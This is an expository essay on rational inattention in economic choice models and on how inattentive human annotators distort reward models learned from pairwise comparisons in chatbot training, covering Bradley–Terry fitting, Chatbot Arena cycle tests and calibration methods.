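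In any random utility model, removing option 3 from the menu cannot make option 1 less popular. A person takes option 1 from the full menu only when they like it better than both of the others, and they would then also take it if option 2 were the only alternative. This holds however tastes vary and however closely they are related across options, as long as their distribution is the same for both menus. Dean and Neligh found violations of this rule in the laboratory.

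This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, which applies to one menu at a time. The smaller menu corresponds to a random utility model in which option 1 has a payoff of minus infinity, and the larger menu corresponds to one in which its payoff is finite.

Improving an option can reveal whether people choose what to learn. Matějka and McKay prove that, under the Shannon cost, making an option better in some states and worse in none never causes people to choose it less often on average. If people's information is fixed, such an improvement can make them choose the option less often. In Matějka and McKay's example, two states are equally likely. Option 1 pays −2 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, and option 2 pays 0 in state 1 and −2 in state 2. The person sees option 2's payoff with an error of at most 1, which is enough to identify the state, so they choose each option half the time. If option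 2 improves to pay 0 in both states, the same signal no longer contains any information about the state. The person then always chooses option 1, which pays more on average.

### Mistaken beliefs that look like tastes

Suppose the two roads are equally likely to be faster, but one driver believes A is faster on 70% of days. She has a Shannon cost with λ = 5, and taking the faster road is worth 10 to her, whichever road it is. She plans her attention around the odds she believes, so she takes A on 96% of the days when it is faster and on 30% of the days when B is faster.

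An analyst sees these choices, knows λ and assumes that the driver knows the true odds. Over all days, she takes A 63% of the time, so her average log odds are 0.54. Subtracting this from her log odds in each state, and multiplying by λ, gives

- 5 × (3.17 − 0.54) = 13.1 when A is faster
- 5 × (−0.83 − 0.54) = −6.9 when B is faster

The driver gains 10 from taking either road on its good days, but the analyst concludes that she gains 13.1 from taking A on its good days and only 6.9 from taking B on its good days. The analyst mistakes her wrong belief for a fondness for road A worth 3.1 a trip.

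The error comes from the average. The driver's plan uses an average based on her own prior, which has log odds of 1.17, while the analyst uses the average in the data. In general, the inferred payoff advantage of option i over option j is too high by

λ [log(P̂(i)/P̂(j)) − log(P(i)/P(j))]

where P̂ is the average under the chooser's prior and P is the observed one. This amount is the same in every state, so it cancels when the analyst compares states. The driver's advantage from taking A really does differ by 20 between A's good days and B's. Kristensen and Zhu's method for insurance data relies on the same cancellation.

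A driver with correct beliefs, the same λ and gains of 13.1 and 6.9 would make exactly these choices, so no test on these data can detect that this explanation is wrong. Detecting the error requires outside information. If we know from traffic records that both roads save the same amount of time, the driver must either like road A or be wrong about the odds. Telling her the true odds would show which. If she was wrong about them, she will start choosing correctly on 88% of days for each road. If she likes road A, she already knew the odds and her choices will not change.

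Stronger wrong beliefs distort the analyst's estimates more. If a driver thinks A is faster on 90% of days, she never takes B, and an analyst who assumes the driver knows the odds are even will infer a fondness for A of at least 6.6. The driver will also find it hard to correct her belief if driving on B is her only way to learn how fast it is.

### Options people never notice

In a consideration-set model, a person notices only some of the options and picks their favourite among those. Rational inattention can also leave options unchosen, but as Matějka and McKay point out, the person knows that every option exists and is unsure only of what each is worth.

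Without some restriction on what people notice, their choices reveal nothing about their preferences. Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *A Random Attention Model*, observe that someone who notices only one option at a time could make any choices, whatever their preferences. They assume only that removing an option cannot lower the chance that a person notices exactly a given set of the remaining options. For example, a person who reads only the first page of an online shop's search results notices the same items after the shop removes something from page two.

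This assumption lets researchers infer some preferences. Suppose people choose x more often when y is available than when it is not. The increase cannot come from people who didn't notice y, because adding y does not make people more likely to notice any set of options that excludes it. Some people must therefore have noticed both x and y and chosen x, so they prefer x to y.

Costly attention can make this inference wrong. In the three-option example, adding option 3 raises the share choosing option 1 in state 1 from 0% to 5%. An analyst who applied the consideration-set model to choices in that state would conclude that the person prefers option 1, which pays 0, to option 3, which pays 10. The person chose option 1 by mistake, but the model assumes that people know the worth of every option they notice.

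Preferences and attention probably both vary in most populations. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, reviews how economists have tried to separate them. Some survey people about which brands they know. Others assume that a variable such as advertising affects either what people notice or what they like, but not both. Still others run experiments that make the relevant information obvious, for example by printing the sales tax on the price tag. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) needed only variation in prices to separate preferences from attention, but their result covers two specific models of how people notice options.

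Patel studies a model in which shoppers can buy one good or nothing. They all value the good equally, but consider it only if its price is below a threshold that varies from person to person. This model can fit any demand data that fit the usual alternative, in which everyone considers the good but values it differently, and income has no effect on choice.

Suppose the share of shoppers who buy falls steadily from 100% at a price of $0 to zero at $10. If tastes vary, shoppers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $10. If thresholds vary instead, the thresholds are spread evenly between the same two prices, and every shopper values the good at $10 or more. Now suppose the price rises from $4 to $6.

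| | Varied tastes | Varied thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to the 40% who still buy | $2 each | $2 each |
| Loss to the 20% who stop buying | $1 each on average | at least $6 each |
| Average loss over all shoppers | $1 | at least $2 |

If tastes vary, the people who stop buying a good when its price rises are those who barely wanted it, whereas if thresholds vary, they wanted it as much as anyone but have stopped considering it. Patel proves that if thresholds are the cause, the standard model always understates the losses from the price rise.

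Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, brings unfamiliar options into the theory of costly attention itself. Someone buying health insurance may not understand what each plan covers, and may not know how ill they will be. Clearer plan descriptions help with the coverage but not with the illness. In Engh's model, the person knows which kinds of plan are on offer but not which is which, as with prizes behind closed doors. The choice rule becomes

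P(i|ω) = φ(i)^η P(i)^(1−η) exp(u(i, ω)/λ) / Σ_j φ(j)^η P(j)^(1−η) exp(u(j, ω)/λ)

where φ(i) measures how often the person would come across plan i before looking for anything in particular, and η, between 0 and 1, is the relative cost of identifying plans. If η is 0, this is the Matějka–McKay formula. If η is 1, it is an ordinary logit with weights for exposure.

When η is above 0, people sometimes choose a plan that is worse than another in every state, which they would never do under the standard Shannon cost. Suppose one plan is always worth 5 less than the other, λ is 5 and η is ½. People choose the worse plan 12% of the time if they come across both equally often, and 29% of the time if they come across it three times as often as the better one.

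The analyst can recover η when a new plan arrives. If the new plan leaves the relative exposure of two existing plans unchanged, the change in their log odds in each state is 1 − η times the change in their average log odds. For example, if the average log odds rise by 1 and the log odds in each state rise by 0.6, η is 0.4. Different states and pairs of plans should all give the same value, which makes the model testable. The analyst needs state-dependent choice data and evidence that the new plan did not push one of the old plans down the page.

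### Leaving information unrestricted

An analyst who cannot tell which explanation is right can avoid choosing one. Gualdani and Sinha (2020), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, assume that people update by Bayes' rule and pick the best option given their information, but do not restrict what that information is. They look for every combination of payoffs and priors that could have produced the choices under some information.

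Suppose a task is worth $1 more than average to half the workers and $1 less to the other half, and 70% accept it. The analyst wants to know the task's average value to workers, including the wage.

| What the analyst assumes workers know | Average worth of the task |
|---|---|
| Everything | $1.00 |
| Nothing | $0 |
| What is worth learning with a Shannon cost, λ = $1 | $0.21 |
| Anything from nothing to everything | −$0.43 to $1.00 |

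The first three assumptions give different exact answers. The last gives a range that contains all three and includes both positive and negative values. At the bottom of the range, every worker who suits the task accepts it, and so do 40% of the others. Five in seven of those who accept are therefore suited to it, which makes accepting worth $0.43 more than the average, just enough to break even.

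More variation in the wage narrows the possible range of the average worth. If 20% of workers accept when the wage is $1 lower, the average worth at the original wage must be between $0 and $1, even if workers know different things at the two wages.

Gualdani and Sinha imagine a mediator who knows the state and recommends an option to each person, because checking every possible information structure directly would be infeasible. Some information structure explains the choices exactly when the mediator could produce them using only recommendations that people would want to follow. This is the NIAS condition again, except that the analyst need not observe the state and so searches over all the ways choices and states could be related. For given payoffs and a given prior, the search is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

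They apply the method to survey data on the 2017 general election in the United Kingdom. Voters know how far each party is from them on a few well-known issues, but may be unsure about the candidates' qualities and more technical policies. Several conclusions about what voters want hold if all voters are fully informed about these other matters, or if none know anything about them, but not for every kind of information in between. In simulations, wrong assumptions about information also led to estimates far from the true preferences.

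Even without restricting what information voters may have, the method can predict what they would do if fully informed. Gualdani and Sinha find that fewer people would abstain and that the Conservative and Labour parties would lose votes. The method cannot determine how much effort voters would save.

### What simpler information is worth

Suppose a free app now tells every driver which of the two roads is faster and how to take it. All four explanations fit the drivers' past choices equally well, but they imply very different benefits per trip from the app.

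| Explanation | Gain from better choices | Effort saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly attention | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Varied tastes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed information | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Unnoticed options | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

If attention is costly, an evaluation that counts only better choices would miss more than half of the app's value. If tastes vary instead, drivers on the slower road have a good reason to take it, and the app is useless.

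Telling the driver who overestimates road A that the odds are even would raise her share of correct choices from 83% to 88%. She needs to be told only once, which is simpler than giving her an app. An analyst who mistook her belief for a taste for road A would expect no benefit from telling her.

In Patel's model, 40% of shoppers don't consider the good when it costs $4, and drawing their attention to it would be worth at least $6 to each of them. If varied tastes explained their choices instead, these shoppers would have already considered the good and not wanted it.

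In Brown and Jeon's insurance estimates, offering fewer plans helps buyers only until the cuts remove plans that suit unusual needs. Engh argues that the best menu may be smaller than these estimates suggest, because buyers in the model know some of their own needs without effort. Having many specialised plans is less useful if people have to work out which one suits them. Engh did not re-estimate the model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

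Engh also proposes a way to help people without estimating their utilities. A website should show an option more often if people choose it more often than they come across it, and less often if they choose it less often. In the example with two plans and equal exposure, people choose the better plan 88% of the time. If the site adjusts exposure to match, they can make the same choices at an attention cost 0.8 lower. They do even better by changing their choices, and end up with the worse plan only 2% of the time. The rule works because people in the model have correct beliefs and their choices already balance payoff against effort. If drivers wrongly believe that road A is usually faster, a navigation site that follows the rule will promote road A.

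## What inattentive comparisons hide from a preference learner

Companies that build chatbots also infer values from choices. They pay people to compare pairs of answers and feed the results to a *preference learner*, an algorithm that infers a reward function from human choices, ratings or demonstrations. These people often read quickly, and some differences between answers take effort to find.

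### How reward models learn from comparisons

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. In one of their examples, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. The annotator prefers the answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source over the one that names Jacob Zuma.

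Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. This number, r(x, y), is the reward for answer y to prompt x. Training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of choosing y over y′ equal the difference in reward:

log[P(y chosen)/P(y′ chosen)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with a high reward, and penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but uses the same equation.

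Suppose annotators compare two computer programs, one of which has a security flaw on its fortieth line. Everyone who finds the flaw prefers the other program, but if hardly anyone reads that far, the annotators will split almost evenly. The equation then implies that the two programs are almost equally good.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the answers so that 300 annotators had to move a mouse over the words to read them. The annotators skipped the later parts of answers more than the earlier parts, so a flaw in a later part would influence fewer choices than the same flaw in the first sentence.

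### A model of inattentive comparisons

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models comparisons like these by adding two terms to the Bradley–Terry equation:

log odds = d + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the annotator would see after taking in all the relevant information. The nonnegative *attention multiplier* β scales the effect of this difference on the choice. The default d covers everything that favours one answer regardless of its merits, such as its position on the screen. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case with d = 0 and β = 1.

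A reward difference of 0.2 with β = 1 gives log odds of 0.2, so 55% of annotators choose the better answer. A difference of 4 with β = 0.05 gives the same 55%. Xing describes the first comparison as hard because the answers are close in reward, and the second because the difference is hidden.

The equation resembles the Matějka–McKay formula for two options, with the average log odds as the default and 1/λ as the attention multiplier.

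Xing says that rational inattention motivates the equation but does not imply it. The Matějka–McKay formula gives choice probabilities in one state, while the overall share of annotators who choose an answer averages over everything they might have found. The theory also derives the default from the prior, the payoffs and λ, whereas Xing leaves it free so that it can include effects such as answer order. The equation does hold exactly if Δ is the payoff difference in the state that occurred, the choice probabilities are those for that state, and the annotator sometimes chooses each answer.

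If every comparison had the same λ, β would be constant and do little harm. Xing's results depend on β differing between comparisons. Xing shows that it can differ between people using an earlier experiment, in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle changed the log odds six times as much for the most sensitive person as for the least. Eyesight and effort may both contribute to this gap, and β does not separate them.

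### When a single reward can fit

If there are no defaults and β is the same for every pair, the Bradley–Terry model recovers the true rewards multiplied by β. If β varies, there may be no rewards that fit the choices.

Xing's test for this uses loops of comparisons. Write ℓ(A, B) for the log odds of choosing A over B. Some set of rewards fits all the data exactly when every loop sums to zero, as in

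ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0

If rewards fit, each one enters a loop's sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can set C's reward to 0 and define any other answer's reward as the sum of the log odds along a path from that answer to C. Every path gives the same total, so the rewards are consistent. Lipnowski and Ravid's test of a known attention cost has the same structure, but its loops span several menus.

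For example, if 73% of annotators choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, both log odds are 1. The log odds of A over C must then be 2, so 88% choose A.

Passing this test does not show that the rewards are right. Suppose annotators favor bullet points by default, which adds 1 to the log odds that they choose a bulleted answer over a plain one. This default is a difference between two scores, so the log odds still sum to zero around every loop of comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. But the fitted reward includes a bonus for bullet points, and a bulleted answer will rank above a better plain one whenever the plain answer's advantage in log odds, βΔ, is less than 1.

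### How the second-best answer can rank first

When the log odds around a loop of comparisons do not sum to zero, developers can still fit a Bradley–Terry model, but it may be badly wrong. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number.

B and C might be two versions of the same short text, with an obvious error in C, while A takes a different approach that annotators have to work through. The attention multipliers are then low for comparisons with A (ε against B and ε/2 against C) and higher for B against C (5ε). The loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. Any set of rewards would make this sum zero, so no rewards fit.

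The best-fitting rewards are those for which each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. When log odds are small, the chance of winning is approximately 1/2 plus a quarter of the log odds. So if all three pairs are compared equally often, each answer's fitted log odds must have the same sum as its observed ones. Let C's reward be 0, and let a and b be the rewards of A and B:

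- For A: (a − b) + a = ε + ε
- For B: (b − a) + b = −ε + 5ε

The solution is a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. B therefore ranks first, although a majority preferred the better answer in every pair.

The approximation does not cause this. With ε = 0.4, the exact fit gives A a reward of 0.98 and B a reward of 1.11.

| Pair | True difference | β | Share choosing the better answer | Share the fitted rewards predict |
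|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, because B's advantage over C is easy to see. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model's fitted rewards rank answers by their average chance of winning, a voting rule known as the Borda count. A chatbot trained to maximise the reward in this example would therefore learn to give answer B.

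The ranking also depends on which pairs the developers choose to compare. If annotators compared A with B three times as often as each of the other pairs, A would come first by about 2ε/7. Collecting more labels in the original proportions would only make the developers more certain of the wrong order.

### Why more comparisons do not separate the causes

A more flexible model than Bradley–Terry could match all three percentages in the example, but it still could not recover the true rewards. Suppose 60% of annotators choose A over B, so the log odds are about 0.4. All of these explanations fit:

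| Default in favour of A | β | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.4 | any value | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1 | −1 |

Xing proves that, for any set of comparisons and any choice of rewards and attention multipliers, the model fits perfectly if each pair's default is set to the observed log odds minus βΔ. Each pair has three unknowns but supplies only one number, and even unlimited data can only make that number more precise.

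Assuming that there are no defaults helps a learner infer the direction of each difference in reward, but not its size. The direction follows from the majority's choice, which must be right because β cannot be negative. But in the reversal example, rewards of 100, 1 and 0 fit the choices as well as 2, 1 and 0 if the comparisons with A have even lower attention multipliers.

The methods for market data got around this problem by using shifters or records of what people had been trying to learn, but a plain set of comparisons has neither. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar limit. Choices between two answers cannot reveal how the rewards of different answers are correlated, although choices of the best of three can.

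### How many labels a hidden difference needs

Even a developer who knew β and knew there was no default might need an enormous number of labels just to learn which of two answers is better when their rewards differ by δ.

When βδ is small, the share choosing the better answer exceeds one half by about βδ/4. The sampling error in a share estimated from n labels is about 1/(2√n). The excess is larger than the error only if n is greater than 4/(β²δ²), so halving β quadruples the number of labels needed. No method can avoid this scaling, because Xing proves that any method with an error rate of at most 5% needs at least 3.24/(β²δ²) labels.

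The next table has a reward gap of 2, and its third column uses a slightly tighter version of Xing's bound.

| β | Share choosing the better answer | Fewest labels any method could need | Labels for a majority vote to be 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 82 | about 270 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | about 8,100 | about 27,000 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative about the reward difference when annotators' choices split almost evenly, because a small change in reward then moves the choice probability most. But when β is low, even a large change in reward barely moves that probability, and at β = 0 the labels are coin flips that contain no information about the reward. A developer who looked for near-even splits could therefore spend most of the labelling budget on comparisons that annotators cannot judge.

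### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

We cannot read attention multipliers off votes, but we can detect loops that fail to close. Xing looked for such loops in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. The items in these loops are whole models rather than single answers.

The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

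Xing measured the share of the variation in log odds that forms cycles, which no set of rewards can produce. This share is 31% in the reversal example and was 4.2% in the Arena votes. Sampling noise alone would produce some cycles, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and rarely reached the observed level (p = 0.008).

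The result is statistically clear, but the misfit is small, and the evidence weakens (p = 0.06) when ties count as half a win for each model. Coding questions had the largest cyclic share, at 8.1% against the 4.5% expected from noise, though the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Xing considers the coding result suggestive because code is hard to evaluate. But mathematical answers can be just as hard to check, and mathematical questions showed no excess.

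Xing also warns that cycles can instead come from pooling votes across many people and many prompts. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Every voter is attentive and consistent, yet two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses the same idea to explain why the choices of language models themselves sometimes form cycles. The Arena test is therefore evidence against a single reward for the pooled votes, but it does not show that inattention causes the cycles.

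A larger study found a pattern that seems to contradict the attention explanation. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and estimated how strongly votes respond to a given difference in score. The response was 1.37 times as strong between versions of one model as between unrelated models, and 1.26 times as strong between different sizes of one generation. For example, the larger Llama 3 model won 64.7% of decisive votes against the smaller one, whereas the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%.

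Bakshi and colleagues argue that limited attention predicts the opposite, because near-copies should be hard to tell apart. That depends on what makes a comparison hard, since two similar answers side by side may be easy to compare because they differ in only a few places, as B and C did in the reversal example. Related models also tied more often, in 44% of votes between versions of one model against 35% between unrelated models, so dropping ties removes many votes in which people saw no difference. Counting ties as half wins lowers the multiplier from 1.37 to 1.19. Xing's equation can fit either pattern because β may take any value for any pair, so neither pattern is strong evidence for it.

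Correcting for related models barely changed the order of the leaderboard. But a leaderboard averages over many prompts, while a reward model scores individual answers, so these results don't show how large the errors in reward models are.

### Separating what people want from how they choose

The problem extends beyond comparisons. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limits. The observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from the behaviour.

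They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything. Suppose an annotator always picks the longer answer. These explanations all fit:

- The annotator wants nothing in particular and picks the longer answer regardless.
- The annotator wants long answers and chooses perfectly.
- The annotator wants short answers and always makes the worst possible choice.

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. All three explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A more reasonable account might be that the annotator wants accurate answers and uses length as a rough guide to accuracy. But the program for this account would also have to specify when the annotator relies on length and how much this misleads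 them, which makes it longer. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the wrong explanations. It also doesn't rule out the opposite of the reasonable account, in which the annotator wants inaccurate answers but plans so badly that they choose accurate ones, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program.

Part of this argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not prove that reasonable explanations are complex. But their first result doesn't depend on program length or on that claim, and collecting behaviour from more environments does not get around it, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce whatever the person does in any environment. This is a more serious obstacle than the one in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the behaviour is at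 least known to be optimal.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which define roughly rational behaviour and cannot come from observation alone. Rational inattention is one such assumption. It rules out a person who always makes the worst choice, because people in the theory pick the best option given what they have learned. But it allows a person who wants nothing, so Caplin and Dean had to exclude indifference separately. The requirement in Xing's equation that β is never negative has a similar role. Without it, a majority for A could mean that A is worse, even if there are no defaults.

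### Annotators without a stable preference

Xing's Δ is the judgement an annotator would reach after careful thought, so the model assumes that this judgement exists. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described above. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they often form a preference only when asked for one.

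Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, an annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words. Ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of pairs.

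These inconsistencies do not average out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average, and removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Random answering could lower the ratings even if the inconsistent annotators' views are no more permissive. Random ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 average about 50, so people who answer at random will seem lenient if most prompts are clearly harmful.

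Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain these annotators' inconsistencies, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of prompt. This is a good reply to the claim that a few careless people are responsible. It is a weaker reply to rational inattention, because a person who limits their effort would pass an easy check and still skim a technical prompt that takes work to understand.

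Repeating a comparison shows how stable a choice is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to judge the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 repeats. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is very small. Choices would also be unstable whether people had a weak preference, missed a difference between the answers, or had no preference at all.

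Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if their choice was switched. Fifty people picked the better of two answers and then explained why, but in 200 cases the screen showed the rejected answer as their pick. They missed 91% of these switches, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

Wu then trained reward models on data with a share of the labels deliberately reversed. Near an even split, reversing a random share f of the labels multiplies the log odds by about 1 − 2f, which has the same effect as lowering β. The rewards keep their order if f is the same for every pair, but may not if f differs between pairs, because β then in effect varies too. In Wu's experiments, reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing those on the clearest 30%.

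Developers could easily miss such errors. They usually judge a reward model by how often it agrees with annotators about which answer is better, and reversing 10% of the labels lowered this measure by less than one percentage point.

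## How a preference learner can allow for inattention

Xing proved that comparison labels alone cannot separate reward from attention, so designers have to add information or assumptions. They can include comparisons whose answers they already know, change the conditions under which annotators work, or record how long each choice takes. They can also infer a range of possible rewards instead of one, or give less weight to labels that seem to have been given carelessly.

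### Calibrating on known comparisons

The most direct approach is to measure β on comparisons with a known reward gap. Suppose one answer is better than another by 1 unit, and annotators choose it 73% of the time when the texts are short and 60% of the time when they are long. The log odds are 1 and 0.4, so β falls from 1 to 0.4. If annotators split 60–40 over a new pair of long texts, the Bradley–Terry model with β fixed at 1 implies a gap of 0.4. Dividing the log odds by the calibrated β of 0.4 gives a gap of 1.

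This correction assumes that β is the same for both long pairs and that annotators have no default. If the difference in the new pair is harder to spot and β is only 0.1, the true gap is 4. If annotators chose the winning answer only because it had more bullet points, the gap may be zero. Comparisons with a known gap of zero can reveal such defaults, because any uneven split must come from something other than reward.

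The experiment with tilted bars that Xing reanalysed shows how much β can vary between people. The experimenters set the gap in steps from 0 to 3. Each step added 0.45 to the log odds for the least sensitive person and 2.70 for the most sensitive, so at a gap of 1 these two people chose correctly about 61% and 94% of the time. A designer who used the pooled figure of 1.14 for both would estimate this gap of 1 as 0.4 from the first person's choices and 2.4 from the second's.

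An experimenter can't measure the quality of an essay the way they can measure the angle of a bar. A designer could instead ask experts to study a few pairs of answers at length, and treat the log odds of their choices as the true gaps in quality. This defines the unit of reward, but assumes that the experts miss nothing important and want the same things from an answer as the annotators do.

The known pairs must also contain flaws about as often as the real ones do. A rationally inattentive person may check carefully when they expect a flaw in half of all answers, but stop checking if flaws are rare. A designer who plants flaws in half of the known pairs could therefore measure a β that does not apply to ordinary work.

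Calibration also takes many labels. With 400 labels on the known long pair, the 95% confidence interval for β runs from about 0.2 to 0.6, so the estimated gap in the new pair could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2, even if the designer knew the 60–40 split exactly.

### Changing the stakes or the effort

A designer who doesn't know any of the gaps can show annotators the same two answers under different conditions. Suppose annotators split 55–45 on each of two pairs of computer programs. The programs in the first pair are almost equally good, while one program in the second pair has a serious flaw that few people find. The designer then highlights the lines where the programs in each pair differ, which raises β to 1 for both pairs.

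| | Reward gap | β at first | Share choosing the better program | Share after highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal programs | 0.2 | 1 | 55% | 55% |
| Hidden flaw | 4 | 0.05 | 55% | 98% |

The highlighting is a cost shifter, like the clear task descriptions in Wang's study of online work. If it changes only β, it multiplies the log odds by the same factor as β. For the programs with the hidden flaw, β has risen twentyfold.

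To recover the gap itself, the designer must also assume that annotators see everything relevant in the highlighted version. If β is really 0.5 there, the gap is 8 instead of 4. Wang's method has the same weakness. The highlighting must also be neutral, because marking the flaws in only one of the programs would steer annotators towards the other, changing the default as well as β.

Changing the stakes relies on a different economic result, Caplin and Dean's theorem on NIAS and NIAC. In Krishnamurthy's restatement, the person faces several environments with different payoffs but the same states, prior and attention cost. A designer could create such environments by varying the chance that an annotator's choice determines which answer they receive. A higher chance makes choosing well matter more, even though the answers stay the same.

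If annotators had a Shannon cost and a fixed default, doubling the stakes would double the part of the log odds that comes from reward and leave the rest unchanged. Log odds of 0.5 at the original stakes and 0.8 at double stakes would then mean that, at the original stakes, reward contributed 0.3 and the default 0.2. This still would not separate β from the gap, and people in the laboratory respond to stakes much less than the Shannon formula predicts. When Dean and Neligh raised the reward from 5 points to 95, the pooled log odds of a right answer rose by only about 55%, whereas the formula predicts that they would become 19 times as large. It is therefore safer to use higher stakes to check whether a near-even split moves at all than to calculate reward's contribution from the formula.

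Paying annotators for agreeing with each other is a poor way to raise the stakes. It rewards them for guessing what others will choose, so if most people miss a flaw, an annotator who finds it is better off ignoring it.

Making answers easier to evaluate can be worthwhile even if the designer never estimates β. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of β, so a presentation that raises β from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces that number by a factor of about nine. It would save money even if it made each label five times as expensive. Xing proposes experiments on how evaluation time, access to information and help from AI change what can be learned from comparisons.

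### Inferring a set of rewards

When the data fit many reward functions, a learner can keep all of them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of decisions, and describes this ambiguity as a problem in both fields. The ambiguity does not always matter in practice. The survey cites a system that inferred a single reward function from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. A wrong reward function is more dangerous if a system uses it in situations unlike those in the data.

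Krishnamurthy gives an algorithm that finds every combination of rewards and attention costs consistent with the choices. It needs state-dependent choice data from at least two environments, because with one environment any attention cost would fit. The unknowns are a reward r_m(ω, a) for each option in each state and an attention cost z_m for each environment m. The algorithm looks for values that satisfy NIAS in every environment and, for every two environments m and l, NIAC in its pairwise form:

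G_m(π_m) − z_m ≥ G_m(π_l) − z_l

Here π_m is the revealed information structure in environment m, and G_m gives the expected reward there before attention costs. Including the costs as unknowns greatly reduces the computation. With 20 environments, there are 380 of these inequalities, whereas checking for improving cycles directly would mean examining more than a million groups of environments.

The solution also gives a cost for information structures that the person never used:

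K(π) = max_m [z_m + G_m(π) − G_m(π_m)]

This is the lowest cost at which π would not have been a better choice in any of the environments. It is more useful for prediction than the infinite costs in Caplin and Dean's construction.

The resulting set can be large. Suppose annotators pick the better of two answers 60% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, and each answer is equally likely to be better. Choosing the better answer is worth R₁ in the first environment and R₂ in the second, and choosing the worse one is worth nothing. NIAC implies that the extra attention in the second environment costs between 0.2R₁ and 0.2R₂. The data therefore show only that R₂ is at least R₁, and both could be zero.

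Krishnamurthy excludes trivial answers by requiring every inequality to hold with a margin. The margin has an effect only if the designer also limits the size of the rewards, for example to between 0 and 1.

| Margin | Smallest R₁ allowed | Smallest difference R₂ − R₁ allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The small margin excludes little besides the trivial answers. The larger one also excludes reasonable answers that are consistent with the choices, such as R₁ = 0.5 and R₂ = 0.6. A designer who sets the margin too high will get a narrow set of answers that mostly reflects the margin.

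A set of rewards is still useful because a system can avoid actions that would be bad under at least one reward in the set, or ask people for help when the best action depends on which reward is correct. But the algorithm requires the analyst to know the state. In a comparison of two answers, the state may include which answer is better, and the learner is trying to find that out. The algorithm also assumes that attention costs are the same in every environment. This would not hold across comparisons of medical advice and film reviews if medical texts take more effort to read.

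### YouTube comments

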